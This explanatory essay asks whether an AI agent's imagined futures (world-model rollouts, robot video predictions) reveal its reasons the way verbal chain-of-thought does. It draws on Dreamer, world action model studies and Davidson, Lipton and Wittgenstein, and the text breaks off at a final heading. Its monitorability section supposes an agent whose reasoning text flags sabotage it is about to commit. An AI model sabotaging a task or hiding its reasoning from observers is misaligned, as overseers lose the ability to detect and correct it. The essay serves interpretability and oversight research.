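# Do an AI agent's imagined futures reveal its reasons as verbal reasoning does?

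## What are imagined futures, verbal reasoning and an agent's reasons?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Some agents contain a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, usually given the agent's actions. A sequence of these predictions is an imagined future, or rollout. Many systems can turn an imagined future into a rendered future, which is images or video that a person can watch. Large language models often write step-by-step text before they answer or act, and this text is their verbal reasoning, or chain of thought.

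*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's theory that people reason with simplified mental models, and to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In that system, a second module learned to predict the controller's future inputs from its past inputs and actions. In 2018, David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that its own networks generated.

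An agent produces both its imagined futures and its verbal reasoning before it acts, so they are obvious places to look when people want to know why it did something unexpected.

### Inside a world-model agent

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the third generation of a well-known family of world-model agents called Dreamer. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human play to copy. In an invented scene from such a game, the agent stands at a fork in a mine tunnel. There is iron ore in the wall on the left, and the tunnel on the right runs past lava.

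A network called the encoder first compresses the screen image into a list of numbers, the code z. A second list, h, summarizes what has happened so far. Together, h and z form the latent state, which is the model's internal encoding of the situation. The agent computes all its other outputs from this state.

The agent imagines without new images. Its policy, which maps the current state to an action, picks a left turn. A network called the sequence model combines the old h, the old z and that action into a new h. Another network, the dynamics predictor, uses the new h to estimate the new z, which is the code the encoder would produce if it had the real image. The policy then picks an action from this new state to begin the next imagined step. In training, DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps this way.

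Each imagined state also gets scores. A reward predictor outputs a number for how good the step is by the standard of the task, and a "continue" predictor estimates whether the episode goes on. A further network, the critic, estimates the value, which is the total reward still to come:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.997

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on, and γ discounts later rewards. The critic is needed because rewards continue after the imagined future stops at 16 steps. With this discount, a reward about 230 steps away keeps half its weight. If rewards arrived evenly, about 95% of the sum would come from after the sixteenth step, so a value estimate can depend mostly on things that don't appear in any imagined state.

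The decoder is a network that takes the same latent states, h and z, and outputs only an image of, say, a tunnel wall, ore and a pickaxe. Other networks output reward and value as numbers, which appear in the image only if the game displays a score. Hafner and colleagues included the decoder mainly for training, because a latent state must hold a good deal of information about the scene for the decoder to rebuild the input image from it. The policy and critic learn from the latent states themselves.

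Reward and value change the policy during training. If an imagined action leads to a better return than the critic estimated, the training rule makes that action more likely. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies this as background planning. When playing, DreamerV3 samples its action from the policy "without lookahead planning", though other agents search through imagined futures before they act.

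Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, kept the same division in Dreamer 4, which is built on a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, without playing during training. It can take one of several tasks as an input. Its policy and reward outputs depend on the task and on everything the world model encodes, but no information flows from the task back to the world model, so the task can influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions. The researchers did this to stop the model from confusing what the agent has been doing with what the world will do. As a result, given the same starting frames and actions, the model predicts the same range of futures whether the task is to fetch wood or to find diamonds.

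Some world models produce imagined futures that contain no images. Zidan and colleagues describe one, MuZero, a DeepMind system that predicts only the quantities it needs for planning.

### Verbal reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it, including its own. So if the model writes "the left tunnel has ore" halfway through its reasoning, that sentence becomes an input to every later step, including the one that names an action. This is the mechanical reason for letting a model write before it answers, and it also means that a reader can see the same text the model takes as input. Zidan and colleagues point out that producing this text takes a lot of computation and that each token carries little information. They describe systems that move some or all of the reasoning into latent states, and they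 raise the possibility that "chains of imagination" will replace chains of words. If that happens, what an observer can learn from imagined futures will matter much more than it does while models still reason in words.

### What counts as a reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, most philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which would justify an action to a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which guide the agent in acting. Only motivating reasons bear on why an agent acted as it did. A robot's reason for dropping a cup may be a terrible one, but its owner will still want to know it to understand why the robot dropped the cup.

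The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the classic account of such reasons in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He described a reason as a "pro attitude" that inclines the person towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. The pro attitude can be a desire, a principle, a sense of duty or a passing whim. For example, someone flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that the switch will turn it on.

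Davidson then added a causal condition. A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that, on his view, when someone has several reasons for an action but acts on one, only the fact that it caused the action distinguishes that reason from the others.

Two of Davidson's examples show that an outcome can fail to fully reveal why someone acted. In one, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on. Davidson denied that this desire explains why the man illuminated the room, even though flipping the switch and illuminating the room were the same act. Any picture of what the man expected would show the lit room. In the other example, James goes to church to please his mother, but an observer who knows this still can't tell whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty.

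People usually want an explanation to include a comparison, which Davidson's pair leaves out. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the social-science literature. His first finding was that people ask why one thing happened instead of another (the "foil"), even when they mention only the thing that happened. The philosopher Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both are causes of the same famine, but which one explains it depends on the foil.

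Lipton also discusses a case that the philosopher David Lewis took from his own life. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. His desire to be where he had good friends was a cause of his going to Monash, but it can't explain the choice between them, because he had good friends at Oxford too. An invitation from Monash can explain it, provided that Oxford didn't send one. On Lipton's account, the explanation has to be a cause with no counterpart in the alternative. This makes explaining the choice harder in one way, because someone has to know about the alternative, but easier in another. *Explainable AI* (2017), a companion to Miller's survey, credits Lipton with the observation that a contrastive question asks only for the difference between two cases, so one can answer it without knowing every cause.

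Davidson's and Lipton's accounts can be combined into a definition of a reason that also works for machines. A reason is a feature of the expected outcomes that counted for or against an action and made a difference to the choice. "Expected outcomes" replaces Davidson's belief, "counted for or against" replaces his pro attitude, and "made a difference" keeps his causal condition.

The definition is functional, meaning it describes what the parts of a system do and leaves open whether the system has a mind. Davidson was writing about people and tied belief and desire to the overall rationality of a person's thought, so the definition borrows only the structure of his account. The psychologists Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, whom Miller cites, offer a practical argument for keeping that structure: people treat artificial agents as somewhat human and will expect explanations in the terms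 they use for each other.

A functional definition needs a test, and the natural one is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a process to see what else changes. If we remove only the ore from the left-hand wall and the agent now goes right, the ore was a reason. If the agent still goes left, the ore may still have been a reason, because the lava on the right may have been enough by itself to send the agent left. We would have to remove the lava as well before ruling the ore out. Lipton says his model leaves open how to handle cases with several differences, and such cases are probably common in machines too.

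### Four questions

For the agent at the fork, "why left rather than right?" comes apart into four questions.

1. *What did the agent expect?* Perhaps that it would have the ore within a few seconds and take no damage.
2. *Which features did it value?* The ore and the safety are the obvious candidates, but it could be something that no person would think of, such as the brightness of the left-hand tunnel.
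3. *What did it reject?* The right-hand tunnel, along with whatever it predicted there, if it predicted anything there at all.
4. *What would have changed its choice?* Ore on the right, perhaps, or a bridge over the lava, or a different task.

Knowing what would have followed from a rejected option doesn't tell a user what would have changed the agent's choice, as Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) show in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Given the action the user wanted, a world model can predict what would have happened next. The user then knows where the right-hand tunnel leads, but not how the fork would have had to look for the agent to take that tunnel. To find that out, the researchers trained a second world model that runs backwards in time, from a desired result to the situation before it.

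A good answer also has to be short. Miller found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and settle for one or two causes chosen from many. He also found that probabilities satisfy them less than causes do. If an agent reported only "left 0.83, right 0.17", most people would probably still ask why.

### Judging a record

A record's faithfulness is how closely it reflects the process that produced the decision, and its plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. A story about avoiding lava can convince everyone and still have nothing to do with how the agent chose. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating faithfulness with plausibility, and argued for defining faithfulness explicitly and measuring it separately. They also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since hardly any explanation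 would pass, and called for a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is in practice.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect behaviour of interest from a record, whether or not the record is complete. A record can have either monitorability or faithfulness without the other. For example, an agent's text might leave out most of what went into its decisions but mention sabotage whenever the agent is about to commit it. An observer could use that text to predict sabotage, even though it explains little about the agent's decisions. A full printout of the agent's latent states would leave nothing out, but few people could spot anything in it.

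### Why some trust pictures and others trust words

The hope that rendered futures can reveal an agent's reasons rests first on the agent's architecture. In a Dreamer-type agent, the decoder and the policy take the same latent state as input, so the decoder produces the frames from the same numbers the policy uses to choose actions. The decoder is also trained to match images, and this training doesn't reward frames for seeming reasonable to a person. Finally, a rendered future is a prediction, so it can be checked against what happens. If the frames show a clear tunnel and the agent walks into lava, an observer can see that the agent had predicted something else.

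Some roboticists value explicit pictures for a similar reason. A world action model (WAM) is a robot model trained to predict both future video and the robot's actions. Some WAMs skip the finished video to save computation and pass the video model's internal features straight to the part that picks actions. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, call such features "less interpretable, harder to inspect" than an explicit visual plan.

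One argument for trusting words more is that a single sentence can address all four questions, in the form people already use to explain themselves. An example is "I went left because the right-hand tunnel has lava, and I'd have gone right if there were a bridge." A frame of iron ore addresses only the first question. Another argument is that a language model's text becomes input to its later steps, whereas DreamerV3's frames are only shown to the viewer.

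Neither argument from the wiring fully establishes that the text or the picture reveals the agent's reasons. A sentence can be in a model's input without affecting what the model does next. Two networks can also take in the same latent state but depend on different parts of it, so the decoder can draw the ore in fine detail while the policy responds to something barely visible in the picture.

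## Does the agent act on the future that it renders?

A rendered future is good evidence of why an agent acted only if the agent used it to choose the action. Most agents work with latent states rather than pixels, so this depends on whether the latent states behind the frames are used to compute the action. If they are, changing them might change what the agent does. Otherwise, the agent would have acted the same way without the frames, even if they are perfectly accurate. Five common designs differ on this point.

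### Dreamer and the latent planners

Dreamer's policy learns from imagined futures, but during play it maps the current latent state straight to an action. Someone watching the agent at the fork in the mine could run its world model forward and decode the result into a video of the left-hand tunnel, but the agent would have turned left whether or not anyone made that video. Imagined futures like the one in the video did make a left turn more or less likely during training. But a huge number of imagined futures shaped the policy, many of them from earlier and worse versions of the world model, and a video made today can't show which ones mattered.

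Other agents do look ahead while acting, including TD-MPC2, a planner for simulated control tasks, and V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 that takes robot actions as input. Both start with many candidate action sequences and use a world model to predict the latent states each would lead to. TD-MPC2 scores each sequence using learned predictions of reward and value, while V-JEPA 2-AC uses the distance between the predicted latent state and that of a goal image. The planner then samples new candidates near the best ones and repeats the process a few times. It carries out the start of the best sequence and plans again from the next observation.

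In these planners the imagined future determines the action, but the planner never renders it. Zhang and colleagues place TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2 among the models that learn to predict future latent states without reconstructing pixels. Watching such a future requires training a separate decoder, whose output doesn't affect the planner's scores. A video of the chosen sequence would also leave out the many candidates the planner rejected.

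*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system called Deep Visual Foresight, which predicted future pixels from a robot's possible actions and used those predictions to plan. A later planner, PlaNet, predicted compact latent states instead, so it could plan without decoding them into images. This reduced the computation needed for planning, but it also meant that PlaNet didn't use predicted images to choose its actions.

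### Generating a video and then inferring the actions

An imagine-then-execute model first generates a video in which the robot carries out the task. A second network, often an inverse dynamics model, then infers which movements would produce what the video shows. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, express the idea in an equation, which in simplified notation is:

p(a|o,l) = ∫ p(v|o,l) p(a|o,l,v) dv

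Here o is what the robot's cameras show now, l is the instruction in words, v is a future video and a is a short sequence of actions. The term p(v|o,l) is the probability that the model generates video v given o and l, and p(a|o,l,v) is the probability that it then picks actions a. The integral averages the second probability over every video the model might generate, weighted by how likely each video is. In practice the robot generates one video and picks actions to go with it, rather than calculating the integral.

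Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug. In 70% of its generated videos the gripper takes the mug by the handle, and in 30% by the rim. After a handle video, the arm approaches from the side 90% of the time, and after a rim video only 20% of the time. The overall probability of an approach from the side is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

A second robot might generate the same videos but approach from the side 69% of the time regardless of which one it generated. Its overall probability of approaching from the side is also 0.69, and the equation holds for it too. When p(a|o,l,v) is the same for every v, it comes out of the integral and the video probabilities add up to 1, leaving p(a|o,l) on both sides. So the equation describes the order in which a model computes things, but it doesn't guarantee that the video affects the action. To tell the two robots apart, we have to hold the camera image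 and the instruction fixed, change the video and see whether the actions change.

Actions depend most closely on the video when the action module has little other information. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) describes a test in which two video models generated futures for unfamiliar tasks and a fixed module recovered the robot's movements from them. On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, both models succeeded in at most 0.4% of trials. The failed videos showed grippers with physically implausible fingers and objects that contradicted the scene, and these defects carried over into the recovered poses. An observer can therefore look at the video and see where the bad movement came from.

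Other designs deliberately let the robot's actions depart from the generated video. The action model in *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026) receives the generated frames together with real camera images. It follows the generated frames only loosely, so it can correct their spatial errors. If the video shows the gripper two centimeters to the left of the handle and the arm grasps the handle anyway, the robot works better, but the video is a less accurate guide to what the robot did.

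### Generating video and actions together

A joint model produces the video and the actions in one process, usually by denoising. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps until some form a video and the rest form a sequence of actions. *Sparse-WAM* (2026) describes how the action tokens take in information from the future-frame tokens during this process, so the unfinished video can influence the actions as they form.

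The actions can also influence the predicted future. *LiLa-WAM* (2026) reports that replacing the action tokens partway through denoising changed the predicted future features, especially at the late steps, when the model had nearly fixed the actions. A frame of the gripper at the handle may therefore be partly a result of the chosen action. In some models, it is entirely a result of that action. *GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) points out that LaWAM generates its picture of the next subgoal from actions that the policy has already predicted.

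A match between an agent's predicted frames and its behavior is weak evidence that the frames guided the behavior. *GreenWAM* (2026) decoded its robot policy's predictions each time the policy replanned and compared them with what the camera showed after the robot had acted. In a successful episode on familiar scenes, the predicted frames followed the real ones to the end. We would expect that match if the frames had guided the actions, but also if the actions had guided the frames, or if something earlier in the network had produced both.

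### Learning from video but not imagining at run time

Generating video is slow, so some models learn to predict it during training but skip that step when they act. Fast-WAM, which Yuan and colleagues presented in March 2026, is the best-known test of whether skipping it hurts performance. During training, one part of the network learns to predict future frames and another learns to predict actions. Both can use the current frame, but the researchers blocked the action part from using the future frames. At run time, Fast-WAM doesn't generate a future, so there is none to render. The video part processes the current frame once, and the action part works from the resulting features.

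Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with three versions kept as similar to it as possible. One generates video and actions jointly, another generates the video first, and the third has Fast-WAM's architecture but was never trained on video prediction. They tested all four on LIBERO and on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with more than 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

| Version | Imagines at run time? | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
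|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint version | Yes, along with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video-first version | Yes, before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Without video training | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Dropping imagination at run time changed the average success rate by about a point in either direction, while dropping the video training lowered it by 8 points on RoboTwin and about 4 on LIBERO. The researchers also had a real robot fold towels after training on 60 hours of human-controlled demonstrations. The version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time and was the slowest. The versions with video training did far better and were roughly comparable. The video-first version succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM finished faster than it did. Fast-WAM computed each batch of actions in 190 milliseconds, compared with 810 for the video-first version.

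These results show that a robot can do well on these tasks without imagining anything, but a robot that does imagine the future may still act on what it imagines. To find out, we'd have to give it a wrong imagined future and see whether its actions change. The task-by-task results weakly suggest that the versions that imagine did behave differently. In uncluttered scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully 90% of the time, compared with 52% and 50% for the versions that imagine. It moved the stapler onto a pad successfully 77% of the time, compared with 85% and 89% for the others. The imagined frames could be responsible for these gaps, but so could ordinary variation between separately trained networks.

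Even without generating frames, Fast-WAM might act on information about the future, because video training could have left it in the model's features. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) tested this by erasing the future-related part of the features that its action part receives. Fast-WAM's actions hardly changed. The same erasure clearly shifted the actions of the paper's own model, RelayWAM, which has extra layers to convert information about the future into a form the action part can use. So video training may help Fast-WAM mainly by improving how it represents the present scene.

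*Dreaming when Necessary* (2026) describes a robot model that generates an imagined future at some steps and acts without one at others. An observer of such a model needs a log of which steps had an imagined future, because a video rendered afterwards for any other step would look the same as one generated during the run but would have played no part in the model's action.

### Tampering with the predicted future

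*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026), a Samsung-led study, first compared two matched pairs of separately trained policies, then tested how a policy acts when given a wrong future. In each pair, only one policy's action tokens had access to the generated future. On 24 familiar tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, the policies with access did worse, by 2.33 and 4.00 percentage points. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes things like the camera angle, lighting, object layout and wording of LIBERO's tasks, they did better, by 16.14 and 14.93 points.

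Tang and colleagues acknowledged that comparing separately trained policies can't establish that the generated future influences actions at run time, because access to the future during training might simply have produced a better network. So they altered the future while policies with access to it were running. They made the changes in two latent slots that hold the predicted future, not in rendered frames, and left the slot for the current frame alone.

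In one intervention, they mixed random noise into both future slots at strengths of up to 0.50, while preserving each channel's average and variance. Even at the highest strength, the noise changed the predicted actions by less than 1%, and success rates barely changed. In the other, they swapped the two slots so that the later part of the future came first. At the strongest setting, the swap changed actions by 2.30–2.41% on the familiar tasks and by 12.79–14.36% under the shifted conditions. Success on the familiar tasks still fell by 6.08–11.08 points, presumably because a gripper that is slightly off can miss an object altogether. Under the shifted conditions, success fell by 24.24–32.37 points.

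The swap is good evidence that these policies use their predicted futures, since nothing else changed. Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies depend mainly on how a predicted future is organized in time, much less on its exact content.

This doesn't overturn Yuan and colleagues' results. Both teams found little or no benefit from imagination on familiar tasks, and Yuan and colleagues tested only on familiar tasks. Half of their RoboTwin scores came from heavily randomized scenes, but their training data included 25,000 demonstrations from such scenes. The teams do differ about video training. Tang and colleagues found that a policy trained only on actions did best on the familiar humanoid tasks. Adding video prediction did help on LIBERO-Plus, raising success from 77.96% to 81.22%, and it made the predicted actions more accurate on real-robot recordings held out from training. Tang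 and colleagues used a different base model for these comparisons, so it's hard to tell whether the model or the tasks explain the disagreement.

In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (September 2026), Zhou, Ni and colleagues tried to settle whether robots need to model the future at run time. They followed Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and compared two policies that differed only in whether the action part could take in the future tokens.

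| Test on LIBERO tasks | With the future | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed conditions (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, no examples | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them | 69.90% | 5.90% |

The gap of 14 points on LIBERO-Plus is close to what Tang and colleagues found, but the two results aren't wholly independent, because both teams built their comparisons on Fast-WAM. The last row is the most telling. The training videos of the new tasks had no record of the robot's actions, so they could train the video part of the network on what to do but couldn't directly train the action part on which commands to send. The policy gained 64 points from those videos when its action part had access to the future tokens, and under 4 points when it didn't. Some information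 about what the task involves must have reached the action part through the predicted future.

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the future the robot has to generate. Without retraining the policy that uses the future, they stopped refining its video after the first of ten denoising steps. At that step, the future tokens going into the video network are pure noise. On one of LIBERO's four task suites, this single pass still beat the policy without a future by 26.44 points under changed conditions and by 89.8 points on new tasks with video. The other nine steps, which turn the noise into a clear video, added at most 1.8 points on any test and slightly reduced success under changed conditions.

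It may seem odd that pure noise can help a robot to act. The answer lies in what the video network learns to do with it. Zhou and colleagues train it to predict the difference ε − y, where ε is the noise and y is the true future in latent form. When the input is nothing but noise, it contains no information about y, so the network has to rely on the current frame and the instruction. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is then

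ε − E[y | o,l]

where E[y | o,l] is the average of all the futures that might follow. So to do well on a pure-noise input, the network has to work out roughly what is likely to happen, and the action part can use the features it forms along the way. The noise tokens matter because the network learned to work with them. When Zhou and colleagues trained versions with zeros or learned placeholders in those positions, success on new tasks with video fell from 97.2% to about 10%.

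For the robot with the mug, the average future is a blend of the handle grasp and the rim grasp. Further denoising would turn the blend into a sharp video of one or the other. Zhou and colleagues' Simple-WAM acts after a single denoising pass, and it scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.7% for the policy that generates the full video. If an engineer ran the remaining steps to inspect the predicted future, the video could show a clean rim grasp while the arm reached for the handle, because the sharp details would form only after the computation that the action depended on.

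### Did the noise leave the gist intact?

Mixing noise into a picture at strength 0.50 may leave its gist intact. If so, Tang and colleagues' noise result shows only that the policies don't need fine detail.

Some arithmetic supports the objection. If a strength of 0.50 means an equal mix of the original latent values and independent noise with the same variance, the mixture has a correlation of 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 with the original, so much of the original remains. Large shapes survive even better. If the noise is independent at each position, a network that averages over a four-by-four block reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of four, while a feature that fills the block, such as the body of a mug, keeps its full strength.

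A joint model also learns by denoising, so during training its action tokens take in futures at many levels of noise, but never a future that runs backwards. Part of the difference between the two interventions' effects may come from this difference in training. A swap also changes more than timing, because it fills each slot with completely different content from what belongs there. And since Tang and colleagues left the current frame untouched, the video network may have repaired some of the noise by predicting the likely future again, as it does in Zhou and colleagues' single pass.

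GlanceWAM imagines one latent frame about three seconds ahead and uses it for several batches of actions. Wang, An and colleagues compared frames made with one denoising step to frames made with ten. The one-step frames were visibly blurrier, but the success rate on a set of simulated kitchen tasks was 71.2% with them and 71.5% with the sharper ones. The researchers then overwrote small patches of the imagined frame with the matching part of the current observation. The actions changed most when the patch covered the place where the gripper met the cabinet door or the mug met the dispenser. So GlanceWAM's actions depend on what its imagined frame shows and where, but hardly on how sharp the frame is.

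I think the objection largely refutes the claim that content doesn't matter, but not the more careful claim that exact content matters little. A better test would replace the predicted future with a different but equally sensible one. For example, if the predicted video showed the gripper reaching for the red cup, the test would swap in a video of it reaching for the blue cup. If the arm then went to the blue cup, we would know that it was following what the frames depict. Neither of Tang and colleagues' interventions made such a swap.

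Policies also vary widely in how much they depend on their imagined futures. In *DeltaWAM* (2026), removing every future token at run time cut success to 0% on all four LIBERO suites. In *PLaW-VLA* (2026), hiding all the predicted future states lowered success only from 97.40% to 93.05%. Such tests can exaggerate how useful the future is, because a network trained with an input may fail just because that input is missing. When Wang, An and colleagues set GlanceWAM's imagined frame to zero, success fell from 71.5% to 61.6%. A version trained without an imagined frame reached 64.4%, so GlanceWAM relied on the frame for some things it could have learned to do without it.

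### Why a cause of the action may not state its reason

If changing the video in the cup experiment from the red cup to the blue cup sends the arm to the blue cup, then the video is a cause of the action. But if the robot's owner asks why it took the red cup, "because its video showed the red cup" explains little, since she will still want to know why the model generated that video.

In the equation for imagine-then-execute models, the choice of cup happens in p(v|o,l), when the model generates one video rather than another. The term p(a|o,l,v) then determines only how to move the arm so that the real scene comes to resemble the video. Whatever favored the red cup had its effect before that step. It might have been a word in the instruction, a habit of the people who recorded the demonstrations, or the cup's position near the gripper, and the video needn't show which.

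A reason has to count for or against an action as well as affect the choice. Intervening on a frame can show only that something in the frame affected the choice. The order of the frames, which had a large effect in Tang and colleagues' study, probably provides the information the arm needs about which way to move and when. A robot needs that information whether it is putting a bowl on a plate or in the trash, so the information can't explain why it did one rather than the other.

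*Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) altered a world model's hidden states one image location at a time and found that changes in areas unrelated to the task could significantly affect the predicted action. If a patch of background shifts the gripper sideways, the patch helps cause the gripper's final position, but it is interference rather than a reason unless the system also favors outcomes with that background.

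In one episode from *GreenWAM*, the robot had to arrange blocks and left them in the wrong order. Its predicted frames had shown that same wrong order, so the policy had not mispredicted what its movements would do. But the frames don't show whether it had misinterpreted the instruction, copied an order that was common in its training data, or gone wrong in some other way. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which the imagined video and the actions agree but both leave out the step that would complete the task. An observer who watched that video beforehand could predict that the robot would stop short, but couldn't learn why from the video.

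## What can words say that a picture of the future cannot?

Even if a robot's video fully determined how its arm moved, pictures can't express some of the things people put into reasons. Suppose a household robot is carrying laundry to the washing machine and its owner asks why it chose its route. A good answer might be: "I'm not going through the kitchen, because people are cooking there. Any route without people would do, and the hall is shorter than the garden. If someone comes into the hall, I'll wait." That answer contains a negation, a "because", a generalization, a comparison and a conditional. The robot's video would show only the hall, with a laundry basket at the bottom of the frame.

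### The man on the slope

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a picture of an old man walking up a steep path. The picture would look the same if he were sliding down the path in that position. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he argued that people think in an inner system of symbols structured like a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor claimed that a picture on its own doesn't express anything that could be true or false.

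Fodor also argues that a picture can't settle which property a thought is about. Suppose that to think "John is fat" is to have a picture of John with a big belly. That picture also gives John some height, and any picture for "John is tall" would give him some shape, so neither picture settles whether the thought is about his height or his shape. A sentence settles it by naming one of them. Similarly, a frame of the hall shows a carpet, a lamp, a wide doorway and no people, and any of these might have been the reason for going that way.

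Many rendered futures are videos. A few seconds of video would show whether the old man is climbing or sliding, but not whether he is climbing to reach the top or to get away from something at the bottom.

Nyíri (2006), in *Wittgenstein's philosophy of pictures*, objects that Fodor left out the end of the passage. There, Wittgenstein says that a Martian might describe the picture as a man sliding downhill, and that he himself doesn't need to explain why we don't describe it that way. On Nyíri's reading, people can misread pictures, but a great many are unambiguous because of how they fit into our way of life.

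This is a fair correction to Fodor, but it helps less with robots. The person who draws a man on a slope and the person who looks at the drawing have both seen thousands of pictures used in the same ways. A world model and its viewer have no such shared practice, so the viewer may misread a frame as the Martian does. Shown an empty hall, the viewer naturally assumes that the policy is responding to the emptiness, when it may be responding to the color of the carpet.

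### Negation and generality

It is hard to express "not through the kitchen" in an unannotated video. A video of the robot going through the hall fits "not through the garden" and "not past the dog" equally well. If the video shows a kitchen with no robot in it, the robot might have just left. A video of the whole house for the whole trip would show that the robot never enters the kitchen, but it would also show that the robot never enters the bathroom or the attic, and nothing in it would single out the kitchen as the room the robot is avoiding.

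The other option is to show the robot in the kitchen and somehow cancel the picture. Wittgenstein gives the example of a drawing of a boxer in a particular stance. A trainer could use it to show someone how to stand or how not to stand, and a historian could use it to record how one man once stood. The drawing is the same each time, so the "not" has to come from the person using it. Nyíri quotes a similar, earlier remark by Wittgenstein: "The intention never resides in the picture itself".

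Wittgenstein explored whether an incomplete picture could express negation, though Nyíri notes that he took the idea no further. In one of his examples, someone shows that he understands "The book is not red" by throwing away the red when he prepares a model. But the act of throwing away the red expresses the negation, so a person who later saw only a blue model of a book couldn't tell that the instruction had mentioned red.

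"Any route without people" raises a different problem, because a picture is too detailed to express it. Sober (1976) recounts that the philosopher George Berkeley criticized John Locke for thinking that an idea could be both general and pictorial. Any picture of a triangle has to show an equilateral, an isosceles or an irregular one, while the word "triangle" covers them all.

Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, call this property specificity. They define it for systems of representation rather than single pictures. A system is "primitively specific" if each of its diagrams fits exactly one possible situation.

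Shimojima, in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*, gives an example that is easy to count. A table has a row for each of six printers and a column for each of six functions. A circle in a cell means that the printer has the function, and a blank means that it lacks it. Nobody can use this table to convey only that exactly two printers have function F1. Whoever fills it in must put the two circles in particular rows and must also decide what goes in the 30 cells of the other columns. The number of different tables that fit the sentence is

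15 × 2³⁰ ≈ 16 billion

where 15 is the number of ways to choose two printers out of six, and 2³⁰ is the number of ways to fill in the other columns. Each of those tables adds a good deal of information that the sentence leaves open.

A video of the future has to specify far more than 36 cells. It can show one route without people, at one time of day, over one kind of floor. A hundred such videos wouldn't express the general rule either. If the routes also happened to have no stairs, a viewer couldn't tell whether the rule was about stairs or people. The viewer also couldn't tell whether the rule applied to routes not shown.

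A picture can't be made general by leaving it vague, because the viewer has to guess what the vagueness means. If a frame blended the mug robot's two possible grasps, a viewer could take the blur to mean "by the handle or by the rim", but could just as well take it for a fast-moving gripper or a smear on the lens.

### Conditionals, comparisons and "because"

To express "if someone comes into the hall, I'll wait", a video could show a person walking into the hall and the robot stopping. But the video shows both events happening, while the sentence predicts neither. A second video could show the robot driving on through an empty hall. A viewer who saw both videos might well guess the conditional, but they would also fit a robot that stopped because its battery was low and drove on after recharging.

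The world model itself is conditional, since it predicts different futures from different starting frames and actions. A rendered future shows only one of those predictions. The rule that connects starting frames and actions to futures is in the network's weights, and a viewer would have to reconstruct it from many videos.

Some comparisons are easy to see in a picture. In Shimojima's table, a person can tell that one printer has more functions than another by seeing which row has more circles. An overhead view of the house with both routes drawn in would show that the route through the hall is shorter than the one through the garden. But that view would have to show a particular length for each route, which the sentence leaves open. It would also have to include both routes, and the robot's own video normally shows only one.

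Knowing that the hall is shorter still doesn't explain the choice. Two robots could render the same overhead view, but one that has to deliver laundry counts the short route as an advantage, while one that has to vacuum as much floor as possible may count it as a drawback.

A video could show people cooking and then the robot turning toward the hall, but the word "because" states a connection between those events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about an old theory that thinking consists of one idea calling up another by association. One idea may cause the next, but the causal sequence doesn't express anything true or false. Likewise, even if the sight of the cooks made the robot turn, the video doesn't state that it did.

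A second video could show the robot taking the kitchen route after only the cooks were removed. But to infer that the cooks had made the difference, a viewer would need to know that nothing else had changed and that the two videos were meant as a test. Neither fact is visible in the frames.

People can see some causes in a scene by watching a video of it, as when a ball hits a vase and the vase falls. But the robot chose the hall because of its own computations, which a video of the hall doesn't show.

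### What the camera would record

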